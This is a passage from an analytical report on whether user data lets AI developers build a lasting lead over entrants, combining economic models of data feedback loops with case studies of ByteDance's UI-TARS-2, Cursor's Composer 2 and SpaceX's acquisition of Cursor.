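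Kongsilp's 2026 shopping experiments are a small example of training that made an agent more reliable at finishing purchases but not better at choosing products. Before training, the agent bought something in 19% of test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on true successes, it bought something in 99%, but the average quality of its purchases fell from 67 to 63 out of 100. Kongsilp used fine-tuning on successful attempts instead of reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't settle the dispute.

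If Yue and colleagues are right, gains from training a model on its own attempts must eventually run out if the base model stays frozen. The incumbent could still gain a great deal before then, because customers pay for answers that are right the first time. But its lead would probably stop growing as it neared that limit, and an entrant with a similar base model could catch up. Where tests can identify a correct answer, an entrant could also make up for lower reliability by letting its model try many times, but it would have to pay for the extra computation.

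If the Nvidia team is right, post-training could keep adding abilities for much longer, so a lead could keep growing. That alone wouldn't make user data decisive, because *ProRL* used problems with answers a computer could check, not customer records. User data would matter if it were a better source of problems at the edge of the model's ability, as Zhang's results suggest it might be. An incumbent can search its logs for tasks its agent completes only occasionally, and those tasks change as the agent improves.

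Some deployment data also falls outside the dispute. When a programmer deletes an agent's code and writes a working solution, the record contains something the model might never have produced, however many times it tried. Training on it resembles distillation, with a person in place of the stronger model. Tencent already fine-tunes its coding assistant on the code programmers finally wrote. Nobody seems to have tested whether such corrections raise a base model's ceiling at scale. A thumbs-up could not raise it in the same way, because it only endorses what the model has already written.

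## Does an early lead in users grow, hold or shrink?

Whether a developer's lead in users grows depends on how much user data improves its model, how many people switch when a product becomes better, and how much a competitor learns from the users it keeps. Economists have modelled this feedback between users and product quality for search engines, maps and other products that improve with use. Their conclusions differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about prices, customers' tastes and whether learning has a limit.

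### A small model of the loop

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for the gap to grow. It is an illustration, not an estimate of any real market. Suppose two firms offer AI models of quality

q = s + a ln D

Here s is starting quality, meaning everything a firm can achieve without user data, and D is its stock of user data. The number a says how much the data helps: each doubling of D raises quality by 0.69a. Users divide between the firms according to the gap in quality:

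U₁ / U₂ = exp(b(q₁ − q₂))

If the products are equally good, each firm gets half the users. The number b says how readily people move to the better one.

Assume that users of both firms provide the same amount of data per person, and that data ages at the same rate for both. In the long run, the ratio of the two data stocks then equals the ratio of users. Let S be the gap in starting quality and G the long-run gap in total quality. Then

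G = S + a ln(D₁/D₂) = S + a ln(U₁/U₂) = S + abG

and so, if ab is below 1,

G = S / (1 − ab)

With ab = 0.5, a starting lead of one point grows to 1.5 points after the firms train on their first round of data, then to 1.75, and levels off at 2. With ab = 0.9, the same lead eventually reaches 10 points, but is only about 7 after ten rounds. If ab is 1 or more, the gap keeps growing until one firm has practically the whole market.

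If a firm doubles its data relative to a competitor's, its users relative to the competitor's rise by a factor of 2^(ab), which is a 41% increase when ab is 0.5. The gap can grow without limit only if doubling the relative data at least doubles the relative users, which is a demanding condition.

A gap that stops growing can still be very large. Suppose starting quality alone would give the better firm 1.2 users for every one its competitor has, or 55% of the market. Its share would level off at 59% if ab = 0.5 and at 86% if ab = 0.9. A regulator therefore couldn't infer from an 86% share alone that the firm's lead would keep growing.

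These results concern a lead in starting quality. An incumbent whose only advantage is a large stock of data is in a weaker position. Suppose both firms have the same starting quality, but the incumbent begins with 100 times as much data. To keep the arithmetic simple, each firm trains only on data from the latest round. The incumbent then has this many users for each of the entrant's:

| ab | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
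|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 63 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 158 | 1,660 | 154,000 |

When ab is below 1, a head start in data eventually disappears, however large it was. The incumbent's many users give it more new data than the entrant gets, but not enough to maintain its share. If data aged more slowly, the lead would last longer but still disappear. A lasting lead requires an ab of at least 1 or some other source of quality.

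When ab is above 1, an incumbent with a large head start can keep the market even if the entrant has a better product. For example, if ab is 1.5 and the entrant's starting quality is one point higher, the incumbent keeps the market if its data puts it more than two points ahead overall. A lead of 3 points would grow to 3.5 and then 4.25. A lead of 1.5 points would shrink to 1.25 and then 0.88, and the entrant would soon overtake the incumbent.

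### What the evidence suggests about ab

The search studies suggest that ab is well below 1 for a large search engine. Allcott's team estimated that Bing would gain little from more data and found no clear loss of users when results got worse, so both a and b look small. Cliqz, a much smaller search engine, still had a lot to gain from more data. A real learning curve may therefore be steeper for an entrant than for an incumbent, which would help the entrant catch up once it had some users.

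But a also depends on who the users are. Schäfer and Sapi found that Yahoo learned more from people with long search histories, so two firms with the same number of records may learn at different speeds. An incumbent whose customers come back every day probably learns more from each new record than an entrant that people try once.

Less is known about b. *Vela* measured a gain of roughly one point of quality per doubling of data, but there seems to be no published estimate of how many customers such a point attracts for chatbots or coding agents. A programmer who can pick another model from a menu may react to a small difference in quality, whereas an office that gets its assistant with its word processor may not react at all. Easy switching lets a better entrant win customers quickly, but it also raises b and strengthens the loop, because the quality an incumbent gains from its data then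 attracts more customers.

### When an entrant can sell below cost

In the small model, firms wait for data to arrive. A real entrant could sell at a loss to attract users, learn from them and make its money later. Hagiu and Wright (2020) worked out when this is profitable in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. The formula below follows that paper, which is a draft of their 2023 article in the RAND Journal of Economics.

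Two firms compete over an unlimited number of periods. Customers are identical, so in each period they all buy from the firm that offers the better combination of quality and price. A product's value in money is its starting quality s plus f(N), where N is the number of periods the firm has already won. The learning curve f rises to a ceiling and stays there. Firms may price below cost. They value a dollar next period at δ dollars now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

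According to Proposition 1 of the draft, the entrant wins every period if its advantage in starting quality is at least Δ, and otherwise the incumbent wins every period. The formula for Δ is easier to read in this equivalent form:

Δ = L(incumbent) − L(entrant), where L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N+1) + δ²f(N+2) + …]

L is the average benefit a firm would get from learning if it won every period from now on, with earlier periods counting for more. The entrant wins only if its starting quality makes up the difference between the two firms' averages. So the winner depends on how much data each firm has today, how much it could still learn, and how soon.

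Suppose that f(N) = N up to a ceiling of 5, and that the incumbent has reached the ceiling while the entrant has no data. The incumbent's average is simply 5. The entrant would gain one point of quality after each of its first five periods. A point that arrives after j periods and then lasts forever adds δ^j to the average, so the entrant's average is

δ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁴ + δ⁵

With δ = 0.9, this comes to 3.69, and the entrant needs a starting advantage of about 1.31. With δ = 0.5, it comes to 0.97, and the entrant needs about 4.03.

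If an entrant's starting quality is 2 points higher than the incumbent's was, its product is still 3 points worse at launch, because learning has added 5 points to the incumbent's. If the incumbent sells at cost, the entrant must price 3 below cost to win customers. It loses 3 per customer in the first period, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. It breaks even in the fourth, then earns 1 in the fifth and 2 in every period after that. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the plan is worth about 6.9 per customer today. With δ = 0.5, it is worth about −4.1, so a sensible investor would refuse to fund it.

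Whether investors are patient enough for this depends partly on how long a period is. If the entrant needs a year for each step up the learning curve, δ = 0.9 means that its investors want a return of about 11% a year. If it needs only three months, the same δ means a return of about 52% a year, so a firm that learns quickly can rely on less patient investors.

The model gives both firms the same discount factor, so it doesn't strictly cover a patient entrant facing an impatient incumbent. Making only the entrant more patient would probably help it too, since it would accept larger early losses. A more serious limitation is that neither firm has fixed costs. The losing firm can stay in the market for free, whereas an AI developer has to pay for researchers and training whether or not anybody buys its product. A real entrant would need enough money to cover these costs as well as the price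 discounts.

The starting advantage an entrant needs also depends on the shape of the learning curve. Some methods need a lot of data before they help at all, such as Cursor's, which uses large batches. If the entrant in the example had to win three periods before its product began to improve, it would need a starting advantage of 2.31 instead of 1.31. But if it had a better learning method, with a ceiling of 8 points instead of 5, it would need no starting advantage. Its product would be inferior at first, but the prospect of a better one would justify the losses.

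### When the product is free

If both products must be free, the entrant in the example needs a starting advantage of 5, however patient its investors are. It can't make up for a worse product with a discount, so people choose whichever product is better today. An entrant with a starting advantage of 2 would look 3 points worse, get no users and learn nothing.

In the model, this outcome is also worse for society. Hagiu and Wright show that when firms can set prices freely, the firm that creates the most value over time wins. When products are free, that firm can lose. With δ = 0.9, an entrant with a starting advantage between 1.31 and 5 would create more value than the incumbent but still lose.

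An entrant can't undercut a free consumer chatbot, but it can try to attract users in other ways, such as giving away features the incumbent charges for or allowing more messages. It can undercut professional coding agents and customer service tools, which usually cost money. Records from these tools also tend to be more useful for training than casual chats, so the data an entrant most needs may come from customers it can win with a discount.

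Free service is a subsidy, because the developer pays for the computation behind each reply. An entrant that gives its product away while the incumbent charges is following the strategy in the model, but only down to a price of zero. The entrant with a starting advantage of 2 needs to price 3 below cost at first. It can do this with a free product if serving a customer costs at least 3 per period, but if the cost is only 1, it would have to pay people to use the product.

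### Learning about one person

So far we have considered cases where what a firm learns from one customer improves its product for everyone, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. A product can also learn from one user and improve only for that user, which is called within-user learning. Their example is Google's Nest thermostat, which learns when a household likes its rooms warm. A chatbot that remembers a user's projects and preferences works similarly.

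Learning about an individual user creates a switching cost that rises with use. Someone who has used an assistant for two years would have to start again with a competitor, even if the competitor's product was just as good for new customers. In the draft, the same formula as before determines whether the entrant wins each customer, but N now counts how often that customer has used the product. The entrant in the example therefore needs a starting advantage of 1.31 to win over a customer once the incumbent has learned everything it can about them.

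A zero price does less harm in this case. If customers think ahead, they will accept a worse product for a while because they expect it to learn about them, and the entrant still needs only 1.31. Customers who look only at today's product would demand the full 5. In a 2024 talk in Toulouse, *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu suggested that users may well be short-sighted about products that learn from data, because they can't see the loop.

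Hagiu's main example from generative AI was a language model that a company customizes for its own use. The model improves as employees use it, but nothing it learns goes into the developer's general model. This kind of learning could continue even under contracts that forbid the developer from training its general model on business data. It wouldn't improve the developer's product for anyone else, so a new business customer could choose an entrant without giving up any benefit from it. The incumbent would keep its existing customers more easily, but its lead in general quality wouldn't grow.

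In the draft's model, within-user learning is also less profitable for the winning firm than across-user learning, because customers realize they will become dependent on the firm and want lower prices in return. With across-user learning, a single customer's choice has no effect on future competition, so customers don't ask for lower prices to compensate.

When both kinds of learning occur together, people also have to guess what others will do. A user who expects everyone else to stay with the incumbent knows that its product will keep improving, and that moving there later would mean teaching it from scratch. The entrant can then lose just because people expect it to lose. Suppose neither firm has data yet, learning from everyone else would add 2 points to a product, and learning about the user would add 1 point after one period. With δ = 0.9, an entrant that everyone expects to fail needs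 a starting advantage of 0.9, even if both products are free. Without either kind of learning, any advantage would be enough.

Expectations also matter if a product improves while customers are using it, as Cursor's Composer does several times a day. In the earlier example with prices, such rapid improvement lowers the advantage the entrant needs from 1.31 to 0.90 if customers choose the firm that is better for them as a group. If they all expect each other to choose the incumbent, the entrant still needs an advantage of 1.31.

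These effects are real but probably weaker than those of a social network, where people join because their friends are there. Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning*, a later article for a general audience, that network effects from data usually cause less lock-in than the standard kind. A chatbot user benefits from what earlier users taught the model even if those users have left, and can switch to another chatbot without persuading anyone else to switch.

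### What happens if the weaker firm keeps some customers

In Hagiu and Wright's model, all customers are alike, so the losing firm never serves anyone and never learns. In reality some people will prefer the weaker product, perhaps because it handles their language better or works with software they already own, and the weaker firm can learn from them.

Cabral and Riordan studied this case in 1994 for firms whose production costs fall with experience until they reach a minimum. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, explain why the weaker firm catches up in that model. Customers' tastes vary so much that both firms always sell something, however far behind one of them is. The leader may sell far more, and its lead may grow for a time, but once its costs are near the minimum, further experience hardly lowers them. The other firm continues to learn from its smaller sales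 until its costs are just as low, and the two eventually share the market equally.

Prüfer and Schottmüller's own model ends in the opposite way. Firms take turns to invest in quality, and there is no ceiling. Raising quality by an amount x costs

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ says how difficult innovation is in general, and α says how much user data helps. Compare a firm that has 80% of the users with one that has 20%. The first small improvement costs the larger firm 0.2α per unit of quality and the smaller firm 0.8α, or four times as much. The larger firm can always improve more cheaply, whatever quality it has reached already, so its advantage doesn't fade as it would on a learning curve with a ceiling.

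For almost any initial gap in quality, one firm eventually dominates. The smaller firm stops investing because it knows the larger one could match any improvement at a lower cost. The larger firm then has little reason to invest either. It keeps collecting data, but mainly as a threat, because it could use the data to push the smaller firm out again if that firm tried to return. A lead in users can therefore hold even when neither firm's product is improving.

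How soon this happens depends strongly on the value of data. Their formula gives an upper limit on the range of initial gaps from which both firms can stay in contention for 20 periods. Possible gaps run from −1 to 1, a range 2 wide. With α and γ both at 0.5, the range in which both firms survive is less than 0.035 wide. With α at 0.1, the formula shows only that it is less than 0.77 wide. A market where user data reduces the cost of improvement only slightly could stay competitive for a long time, even if it eventually tips.

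Only the previous period's users count in this model, so the leader gets no advantage from older data. Fast-ageing data therefore doesn't rule out tipping.

Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel (2026), in *When does quality beat data?*, combine several of these elements. Their products are free, but users have different tastes, so an entrant can attract some people even if most prefer the incumbent. The entrant has an advantage S in starting quality, and the incumbent has an initial stock of data D₀. Each firm's data adds β times its stock to the value of its product, and a fraction γ of the stock survives from one period to the next. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model.) The strength of people's tastes is θ. In the cases where both firms initially have customers and data matters enough, the outcome depends on whether β is above or below a threshold:

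β* = S/D₀ + θ(1 − γ)

Below the threshold the entrant gains users from period to period, and above it the incumbent does. With their values of S = 0.1, D₀ = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the threshold is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Their equations then give the entrant the following share of users:

| Period | β = 0.65 | β = 0.70 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 44% | 37.5% | 25% |
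| 3 | 49% | 37.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 56% | 37.5% | 0% |

A small difference in the value of data decides who wins the market. The incumbent starts with a majority of users in all three cases, so that majority doesn't predict the outcome. In the first case, the entrant takes nearly all users by the seventh period without ever offering a discount.

In this model, β/(θ(1 − γ)) corresponds to the product ab. It is between 1.3 and 1.5 in the table, so one firm takes over unless the two forces balance exactly. With β = 0.25 it would be 0.5. The entrant's quality advantage would then double from 0.1 to 0.2, as in the small model, and its share would settle at 60%. The incumbent's initial data would make no difference in the long run.

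When tastes matter more to users, the threshold rises and the entrant can gain ground more easily. At the threshold, the entrant has the smaller share, and the users undecided between the two firms have tastes closer to what the entrant offers. If tastes become more important, those users choose the entrant. This is somewhat encouraging for a new AI firm that specializes, for instance in a profession or language that the incumbent serves badly.

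The two main models seem to conflict on whether more valuable data helps the incumbent. According to Halaburda and colleagues, Hagiu and Wright find in their published article that the incumbent's advantage shrinks if new data becomes more valuable while both firms are still learning, because the entrant can catch up faster. In Halaburda and colleagues' own model, more valuable data helps the incumbent, a difference they attribute to users' varying tastes. But raising β in their model also makes the incumbent's existing data more valuable, which probably explains part of the difference. A better way to learn from old logs should help an incumbent. A method such as Cursor's, which needs reactions to the current version of a model, makes old logs much less valuable and should help an entrant that can attract users now.

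Halaburda's team also assumes that the benefit from data is proportional to the amount, which fits poorly with the diminishing returns researchers have found in search. With diminishing returns, the incumbent would gain less from each additional user as it grew, so taking the whole market would be harder than the table implies.

### What a pretraining cap changes

A pretraining cap makes it harder for an entrant to begin with a better product. Without a cap, a well-funded entrant could make up for its lack of data by training a larger base model than the incumbent's. It can't do this if the incumbent is already at the cap, but it can still use better algorithms, choose its pretraining data more carefully or design a better product. In Hagiu and Wright's example with prices and δ = 0.9, it would need to gain 1.31 points in these ways. If the product had to be free, it would need 5 points,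 which it might not be able to gain without a larger base model.

The cap also limits the incumbent, because the gap in starting quality shrinks as base models become more alike. In the small model with ab below 1, halving the starting gap also halves the long-run gap, so the cap reduces the lead an incumbent can maintain even as it prevents an entrant from leaping ahead. If ab is above 1, the cap helps the incumbent more than it hurts, because the incumbent's existing data can then be enough to keep the market.

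A cap could also hold both firms to the same maximum quality, if the base model limits what post-training can achieve. This is when the weaker firm catches up in Cabral and Riordan's model. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that a ceiling on quality would have the same effect in their model if both firms always kept some customers. If post-training can keep adding new abilities, the leader could continue to improve at a lower cost than its rival.

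A shared ceiling on learning helps an entrant only if it has customers. In Hagiu and Wright's model, both firms can have the same ceiling and the entrant can still be stuck at the bottom of its learning curve because nobody ever buys from it. Under a compute cap, entrants' prospects would therefore depend heavily on finding at least some customers who prefer their product from the start.

The length of the cap matters too. An entrant that sells at a loss needs time to earn its money back. Hagiu and Wright give a formula for a market that ends after a known number of periods. With δ = 0.9 and the same learning curves as before, the entrant needs the following starting advantage:

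| Periods until the market ends | Advantage the entrant needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 4.36 |
| 10 | 2.61 |
| No end | 1.31 |

The market for AI models would continue after a cap expired, but much larger base models might then make most of what firms had learned from users worthless, just as general models overtook BloombergGPT. If investors expected this to happen in three years, and each step of learning took a year, they would have little reason to fund an entrant's early losses. A short cap could therefore discourage entry more than a long one. Without any cap, however, new base models might arrive even sooner. If they did, a cap would give an entrant more time to profit from what it had learned, but it would also give the incumbent more time to profit from its existing data.

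## Can an entrant get comparable data without a large user base?

An AI developer without customers can pay people to do what users do for free, build practice tasks that a computer can check, have a language model play the user, or download conversations that other people have published. Each method replaces part of what an incumbent's logs contain. Hagiu and Wright's model leaves out these methods and assumes that an entrant learns nothing if it attracts no customers.

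### Paid experts and annotators

An entrant can hire workers to supply the ratings and corrections that users would otherwise provide. A paid programmer reviewing an agent's work can reject a bad edit and write a better one, as a customer would. Meta relied on annotators for most of the judgements behind its AI characters. At Airbnb, conventional annotations gave roughly half the improvement that live records did.

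The cost depends mainly on whether the developer needs a fixed set of records or a constant supply. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour and takes ten minutes to review and correct one attempt, so each record costs about $17. Then 50,000 records, as many as Tencent used for its coding assistant, would cost about $830,000, which many start-ups could afford. Imitating Cursor's live training loop would be far more expensive. If a coding session contains 50,000 tokens, a cycle that uses 5 billion tokens needs 100,000 sessions. Those would cost $1.7 million every five hours, or $2.9 billion a year. An entrant that ran one cycle a month would pay $20 million a year. These prices are assumptions, but the gap is so wide that other plausible figures would lead to much the same conclusion.

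Records from paid annotators can also be richer than ordinary logs. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers and phones by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. To collect examples, ByteDance installed a recording tool on annotators' own computers and had them say what they were thinking as they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, and novices tried to work out unfamiliar ones. ByteDance had first tried adding explanations to recordings afterwards, but found it nearly impossible to reconstruct the annotators' original reasoning. An incumbent's logs have the same limitation, since they seldom show why a user took an action.

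Hired workers are less useful for finding out what people want, because somebody has to choose their tasks. ByteDance estimated which functions of popular applications mattered most and wrote requests for them. An incumbent can read real requests in its logs, including ones its staff would not have thought of.

### Practice tasks and simulated users

In a practice environment, an agent works on a copy of a real computer system, and software checks the result. This gives an entrant a substitute for the agent trajectories and outcomes that an incumbent collects from its users. The checks can also be more reliable than customers' reactions. For example, a customer might thank an agent for a cancellation that never happened, but a check of the booking database would show that the booking is still active.

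The developer pays for engineering and computation instead of labor. ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines and generated tasks for 690 websites. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of separate coding environments. Once such a system exists, another attempt at a task costs little, although the computation it uses might count toward a compute cap.

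The harder problem is making practice tasks resemble real work. Cursor compared public coding benchmarks with CursorBench, its own set of tests. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two widely used benchmarks. The median task description is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. Programmers' real requests involve larger changes and less explanation, so an agent trained on public problems may struggle to interpret them. But CursorBench comes from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers, so a new firm with a few dozen programmers could build a similar set of software tests before it had any customers. This would be harder in law or medicine, where the firm's staff don't do the customers' work.

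A developer without live traffic can use a language model to simulate users' follow-up messages and complaints. The language model plays a customer who makes a vague request, answers questions and objects to mistakes. The extra cost is mostly the computation for running it, so the developer can produce reactions to the current version of its own model whenever it likes.

A simulated customer reflects only another model's predictions of how customers behave, which is why Cursor also trains on live interactions. Accurate corrections may still require experts. In Jin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, annotators had already marked the errors, so simulation made their expert knowledge easier to use but didn't replace it.

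### Public conversations

Public collections such as WildChat supply real prompts and follow-up messages, usually for free. The Qwen experiment with WildChat showed that these collections are more useful than their size suggests. Baumann and colleagues' collection of coding sessions also records which code programmers kept.

These records have three weaknesses for an entrant. The contributors chose to publish their conversations, so private company work is mostly missing. The replies usually came from older models, and although an entrant can have its own model answer the old prompts, it won't learn how the original users would have reacted. Incumbents can download the same files.

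Public data can narrow the quality gap between an entrant and an incumbent if returns to additional data diminish, as they did in *Vela*. An entrant that got its first few thousand examples from public sources would miss only the later, smaller gains, provided the public examples were as good as private ones.

### UI-TARS-2: a loop without public users

ByteDance combined several of these substitutes in UI-TARS-2. It calls the result a data flywheel, but the agent's own practice drives the loop, and no public user base is involved. The starting point was Seed1.6, a ByteDance model, in a version with 23 billion active parameters. One round works as follows:

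1. ByteDance continues pretraining the model on tutorials, videos, demonstrations and the annotators' recordings, mixed with general data.
2. It fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of good examples, which at first come from annotators and synthetic data.
3. It applies reinforcement learning on tasks with some way to judge success, such as questions built from Wikipedia pages and browser games whose scores a script can read.
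4. The trained model attempts more tasks, and ByteDance filters the attempts. Good ones go into the next fine-tuning set, and worse ones go into the data for continued pretraining.

ByteDance repeats steps 2 and 3 more often than step 1. Between rounds, the latest model proposes its next action in a live environment, and a human annotator accepts it or substitutes a better one. This gives ByteDance on-policy corrections much like those a coding tool gets from customers.

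General website tasks had no answer key, so the model itself graded attempts from the text record and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, this grader had an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100, a measure that falls both when a grader accepts failures and when it rejects successes. The grader accepted too many failures, but training still worked. ByteDance says this is because a failed attempt often contains many correct steps, so rewarding it does some good.

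The report gives scores before and after the last round of reinforcement learning:

| Test | UI-TARS-1.5 | UI-TARS-2, fine-tuned only | UI-TARS-2, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 42.5 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 64.2 | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 75.8 | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| 15 browser games (human = 100) | – | 44.3 | 59.8 |

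On desktop and phone tasks, the fine-tuned model was barely better than its predecessor, and nearly all the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Most of the general training tasks took place in a web browser, so the agent learned skills there that carried over to desktops and phones. The computer-using agent from OpenAI, the world's largest chatbot firm, scored 42.9, 52.5 and 71.0 on the first three tests. All of these scores are from 2025, and newer agents have done better.

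UI-TARS-2 therefore shows that a developer can build a competitive agent without first releasing it to the public. It is weaker evidence that a start-up could do so, because ByteDance is very large and also used all of Seed1.6's existing post-training data. ByteDance doesn't say in the report where that data came from, so some of it may have come from users of its other products. The tests have definite outcomes, so they don't measure whether people liked working with the agent.

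Progress stalled in some of the games, and ByteDance attributes this to the starting model's limited reasoning ability. Under a pretraining cap, more practice might not remove that limit for either an entrant or an incumbent.

### Composer 2: users without a base model

Cursor had plenty of users but had never pretrained a large model. For Composer 2, its March 2026 coding agent, it considered three models with public weights and chose Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

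Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi on a large dataset of mostly code. Most of this training used 32,000-token passages. Cursor then extended the model's context to 256,000 tokens and finished with a short period of fine-tuning on coding tasks. The second stage was large-scale reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task several times in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Cursor rewarded good solutions and gave smaller rewards for coding style and clear communication. It also penalized long solutions, and the penalty mattered most on easy tasks, where users would notice a delay.

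The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 came close to the leading models of early 2026 at a lower price. It scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench and 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bugs in public code, is less certain. Using its own software, Cursor measured 65.1% for Kimi, but Moonshot reports 73.0%, almost the same as Composer 2's score. The largest gain was on CursorBench, the test closest to Cursor's product, as one would expect if much of the improvement came from fitting the model to that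 product.

Cursor also found that reinforcement learning raised both the average score and the best score from several attempts at the same task. This is evidence against Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning doesn't add abilities. But Cursor had already added new knowledge through continued pretraining, so reinforcement learning may have had more to draw on.

Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5 followed on May 18, built on the same version of Kimi. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, ranks Composer 2.5 third on a coding agent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and second on cost and time per task. Newer models have appeared since, but this was a remarkable position for a company without its own base model.

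### How much came from Cursor's users?

Cursor's technical report on Composer doesn't show whether the model's improvement depended on user data. It doesn't compare models trained with and without user data, and it doesn't name the sources of the code or the practice tasks. Customers may have influenced the result at several points. Cursor chose a mix of tasks that reflects the most common uses of its product, which it presumably knows from its logs. Its live training loop also supplied experience from earlier versions of Composer. But the report attributes the improvement to continued pretraining and reinforcement learning together, and an entrant could do both with purchased or synthetic tasks.

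Composer 2.5 has the same base model as Composer 2, so any gain must have come from later training or from the software around the model. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, reports a gain of 6 to 11 points on the three tests and attributes it partly to 25 times as many synthetic tasks. If that is right, at least some of the improvement came from data that Cursor generated, though Cursor might have modeled the synthetic tasks on customers' requests. DeepLearning.AI's article lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

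Cursor's loss of market share is also some evidence against the idea that user data compounds into a growing lead. Cursor had a large user base early and trained on data from its users several times a day. But The Indian Express' *Why SpaceX is spending $60 billion to acquire AI coding startup Cursor* (2026) cites reports that Cursor's share of the market for AI coding tools fell from 41% in June 2025 to about 26% in May 2026, while Anthropic reached an estimated 50%. Anthropic had stronger models, and by then it was also collecting data from Claude Code. Under a cap, an advantage in base models would matter less, so Cursor might have kept more of its share.

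### Would a cap allow continued pretraining?

The continued pretraining in Cursor's method is hard to classify under a pretraining cap. It works the same way as ordinary pretraining but starts from a model that Moonshot had already finished. If the cap counted all the pretraining behind a model, Cursor could add only as much as Moonshot had left unused. If the cap counted each firm's run separately, Cursor would have a full allowance of its own, but two companies could get around the cap by pretraining the same model one after the other.

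MIRI's draft treaty would treat the whole of Cursor's work as post-training, because Kimi already exists, and would limit each run to 10^23 FLOP. With 32 billion active parameters, that is enough for

10^23 ÷ (6 × 32 × 10^9) ≈ 520 billion tokens.

Cursor hasn't published its token count, but it probably used far more compute than this in total. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor. Training a model of this size passes 10^24 FLOP after 5.2 trillion tokens. If Kimi's training had taken only that much, Cursor's share would have been 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 30 times MIRI's limit for one run. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI puts Cursor's share of the total at 85%, which would be almost six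 times the base's share.

Existing EU rules would allow this work but would be stricter on Cursor than on most firms that modify an open model. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used about three times the original compute, far above the one-third threshold.

A ban on continued pretraining would probably make models like Composer worse, even if reinforcement learning stayed unrestricted. Cursor tested the effect of continued pretraining on a smaller Qwen coding model. It gave three copies different amounts, then the same kind of fine-tuning and an identical run of reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. An entrant that relied on open models would therefore lose the gains from continued pretraining, which an incumbent might already have built into its own base model.

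### What SpaceX bought

SpaceX gave user data as one reason for buying the AI coding startup Cursor. Elon Musk's rocket company merged with his AI developer xAI in February 2026, secured an option to buy Cursor in April, and completed the purchase on August 14 for $60 billion in stock. IBTimes Australia's *10 Reasons Why SpaceX Spent $60 Billion to Acquire AI Coding Startup* quotes SpaceX's filing, which describes prompts, repeated revisions and software design decisions as valuable data. SpaceX expected that "access to this data will enhance our model training", including for xAI's Grok models.

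xAI already had the posts on the social network X, but Grok 4.3 ranked only 33rd on one coding benchmark. It evidently needed something that a large stock of unrelated user data hadn't given it. Whether that was Cursor's data is less clear, because the deal also brought SpaceX a popular product, fast-growing revenue and a team that knew how to train coding agents. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), an analyst note written before the purchase, says that SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, data flywheel and distribution together.

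The Indian Express reports that Cursor has about one million daily users, so it cost SpaceX about $60,000 per daily user. That price covers more than the data, but it suggests that only very rich entrants can afford to buy an established user base.

The deal also shows that Cursor lacked compute. Cursor (2026) named computing power as the main benefit when the purchase closed, and it had reported a shortage after Composer 2. In an earlier post on Composer 2.5, Cursor had said that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI unit, using ten times as much total compute. So a company with excellent user data and a good open base model still valued its own pretraining enough to give up its independence. A cap might have forbidden that larger model, in which case Cursor's user data would have been worth more relative to compute, and the purchase might have made less sense.

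### Depending on rivals' models

Cursor also sells access to other developers' models, and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor put some of that supply at risk. On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on November 12 and would not provide future models in the meantime. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Its agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner.

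The immediate damage would have been small. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor users' traffic, and customers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts. On the same day, Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor.

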